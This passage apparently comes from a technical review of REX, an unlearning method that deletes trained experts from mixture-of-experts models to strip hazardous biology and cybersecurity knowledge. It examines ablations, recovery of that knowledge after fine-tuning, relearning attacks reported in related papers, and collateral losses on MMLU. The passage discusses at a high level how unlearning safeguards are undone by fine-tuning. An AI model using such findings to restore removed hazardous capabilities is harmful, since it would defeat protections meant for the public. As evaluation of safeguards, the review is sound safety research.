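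A control on Intern-S2 shows that the choice of experts matters. Deleting random original experts barely changed the biology score, whereas deleting the same number of new experts lowered it from 79.4% to 64.3% and left MMLU at about 82%. But by that stage the router was sending most biology text to the new experts, so random original experts had little left to contribute. Jin and colleagues ran this control on one model and one subject. They don't report the effect of weakening the source experts without the training, which would show how much the training adds.

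They did test parts of the training separately, again on Intern-S2 biology. With gradient masking alone, the stripped model scored 68.4%. Adding the bar on general text and the routing losses lowered this to 64.3%, which Jin and colleagues attribute to better separation. The scores with the new experts still attached suggest another explanation:

| Training | New experts attached | New experts deleted | Difference |
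|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking alone | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 |
| All parts of REX | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 |

Deleting the new experts lowers the score on biology questions by about the same amount in both cases. The full method ends with a lower score because the whole model was already about five points worse before the deletion, not because the removable experts contain more of the biology knowledge.

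### Fine-tuning with and without the new experts

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same 250 million tokens of instruction data, with the life-science material removed. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores after this fine-tuning. "RMU alone" uses the same settings as the RMU pass in REX, so its scores differ slightly from those of the separately tuned RMU in the list of nine rivals.

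| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.0 | 84.5 | 78.8 |
| RMU alone | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| REX, experts attached during fine-tuning, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

The last row is the result that Jin and colleagues put forward. In it, the developer finishes all the training in private, with the new experts attached, and then releases the stripped model. Someone who downloads that model can't train it this way, because the developer has kept the experts. The row above is closer to an outsider's position, since the stripped model itself receives more training. Qwen3.5 recovers from 32.4% to 63.0%, or nearly two-thirds of the original model's margin over chance. The fine-tuning data excluded life sciences, so most of this knowledge must have survived both the deletion and RMU.

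On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, these recovered scores are almost identical to the scores after deletion without RMU (63.0% against 62.9%, and 64.6% against 64.3%). Fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU pass but left the effect of deletion in place. The match may be partly a coincidence, and it doesn't hold everywhere. Gemma ends well below its deletion-only score on biology, and all three models do on cybersecurity, where they recover to about 36%. Still, for biology on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, 63% to 65% is probably a better estimate of REX's lasting effect than the roughly 30% measured right after RMU.

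Nobody has reported what happens when an outsider fine-tunes the finished public model, which scores 42.8%. It has already been through instruction training, so more instruction training might change it less. But it may have kept much of the knowledge that returned in the other version.

Attaching the new experts could help because they already answer most biology questions, so training has little error to correct by changing the other weights. The Intern-S2 results give this explanation some support. Its full model scored only 61.9% in biology before fine-tuning, far below the original 83.4%, so the attached experts compensated for RMU less well than on Qwen3.5. After fine-tuning, its public version recovered the most of the three models, rising from 29.6% to 55.0%. Three models are too few to establish the cause, but the Intern-S2 results show developers considering REX that the strong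 result on Qwen3.5 may not carry over to another model with a very similar design.

The comparison with the nine rivals also depends on the version of REX. After fine-tuning, the version trained with its experts attached beats the best usable rival by 20 to 33 points in biology and by 1.5 to 13 in cybersecurity. The rivals had no removable experts to attach. If fine-tuning is instead applied to the model that would be released under each method, REX's lead in biology shrinks to 13 points on Qwen3.5, 11 on Intern-S2 and 5 on Gemma. In cybersecurity, it leads by 4 to 5 points on the first two models and is level with PDU on Gemma.

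A developer could also fine-tune first and then apply RMU, an option Jin and colleagues don't include. Judging by RMU's effect on the original models, this order might give about the same score as REX at release for Qwen3.5, and a considerably lower score than REX for Intern-S2. REX's advantage would then have to come after release, when others fine-tune the model.

*Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, repeated the main pattern in another model with 35 billion parameters, using one set of 16 removable experts per layer for both biology and cybersecurity. After 250 million tokens of fine-tuning, the biology score was 40.8% for the version fine-tuned with its experts attached, 64.0% for the version whose experts were removed first, and 81.7% for RMU alone. The original model scored 82.6%. After a further round of training against jailbreaks,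 again with the experts attached, the public model scored 43.7% in biology and 33.2% in cybersecurity. A developer can apparently update a model in this way for at least one more round without bringing back much of the hazardous knowledge.

### Relearning on hazardous text

An outsider who wants the hazardous capability would fine-tune the model on hazardous text. Neither Jin and colleagues nor *Safin-1.5* reports testing this, so REX's resistance to a deliberate attack is unknown.

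Fine-tuning has reversed the effects of related methods. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that models unlearned with close relatives of RMU fully recovered the lost knowledge after fine-tuning on a small number of samples from the forget set, or on related text. Samples from one WMDP subject also restored knowledge of the other. A model can't learn cybersecurity from biology papers, so the knowledge must still have been there. Unrelated samples did not restore it. Jin and colleagues did see recovery from unrelated text, but they used 250 million tokens.

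*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) suggests how little text an attacker may need. In its experiments, the unlearning method NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score to about 26%, but fine-tuning on just 60 samples from the forget set raised it to 63%. A version hardened against this attack reached only 36%.

REX may do better than these methods, since deleting experts removes weights that an attacker can't restore by small adjustments. But the stripped Qwen3.5 returns to 63.0% when trained on data without any biology. An attacker would start from that remaining knowledge and add to it.

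*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) judges relearning against a model trained without the forgotten data, as Roland and colleagues do. Jin and colleagues had no such version of Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 or Gemma 4, and pretraining one would be very expensive. A cheaper check would be to remove both subjects, fine-tune on cybersecurity text alone, and see whether the biology score rises.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

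Before fine-tuning, the stripped models' overall MMLU scores are 4 to 6 points below the originals' for biology and 1 to 2.5 points below for cybersecurity. These drops seem small, but the models lose far more on the subjects closest to the hazardous ones. The table gives accuracy on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects for the biology experiments, and on its four computer-science subjects for the cybersecurity experiments.

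| Experiment | Original | Stripped model | Public model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9 | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7 | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5 | 59.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8 | 58.5 | 65.3 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7 | 47.3 | 59.2 |

A 20-point loss in ordinary biology and health is a serious drawback in a public model, because many harmless questions concern these subjects. Computer science scores fall about as much, but the subject makes up only 3% of MMLU, so the drop barely affects the average. The final fine-tuning recovers part of the loss, but the public models remain 10 to 17 points below the originals.

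On Intern-S2, RMU alone kept the biology and health score at 85.8%, compared with 68.2% for REX. Jin and colleagues argue that RMU only suppresses answers to the hazardous questions, while REX removes the knowledge together with the subjects around it. The fine-tuning results support their claim about RMU. But their claim about REX means that it removes too much, since a removal method should take out hazardous virology and leave the rest of medicine. By that measure, REX is less selective than RMU on this model. On Gemma, the separately tuned RMU lowered the biology and health score about as much as REX did, to 60.4% compared with 59.8%.

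These losses at least show that REX affects more than the WMDP questions. The stripped models probably haven't just lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, because they still score between 70% and 83% on the MMLU subjects outside biology and health. With L0H14, by contrast, scores on both WMDP and MMLU fell to chance. However, all the tests of hazardous knowledge are multiple-choice, so Jin and colleagues haven't shown that the stripped models also fail to explain the same material in open-ended answers.

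REX hurt mathematics in one case, the cybersecurity experiment on Gemma. The stripped model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. Deleting the new experts accounts for about half of the fall, since the model scored 63.1% with them attached. Before fine-tuning, PDU did better on both tests, scoring 25.1% on WMDP, where lower is better, against 29.4% for REX, and 69.8% on GSM8K. Fine-tuning then reversed most of the loss, bringing the public version of REX to 69.9% in mathematics, compared with 72.2% for the original model after the same training.

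### The version for authorised users

Reattaching the experts restores most of the capability, but how much depends on when the developer does it. Right after the RMU pass, the full Qwen3.5 scores close to its original on biology, while the full Intern-S2 scores more than 20 points below its original. The full cybersecurity models score 6 to 12 points below theirs. After fine-tuning with the experts attached, all six full models score 2.3 to 6.0 WMDP points below the original models fine-tuned the same way. A vetted virologist would therefore get a slightly weaker model than if the developer had not used REX.

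The developer could instead serve that virologist the original model, as with ordinary unlearning, but REX avoids training and storing a second full model. The new experts increase the number of routed experts by about 3% in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 and about 6% in Gemma, and the two versions share everything else. A provider hosting the model can also switch between versions by masking the new experts.
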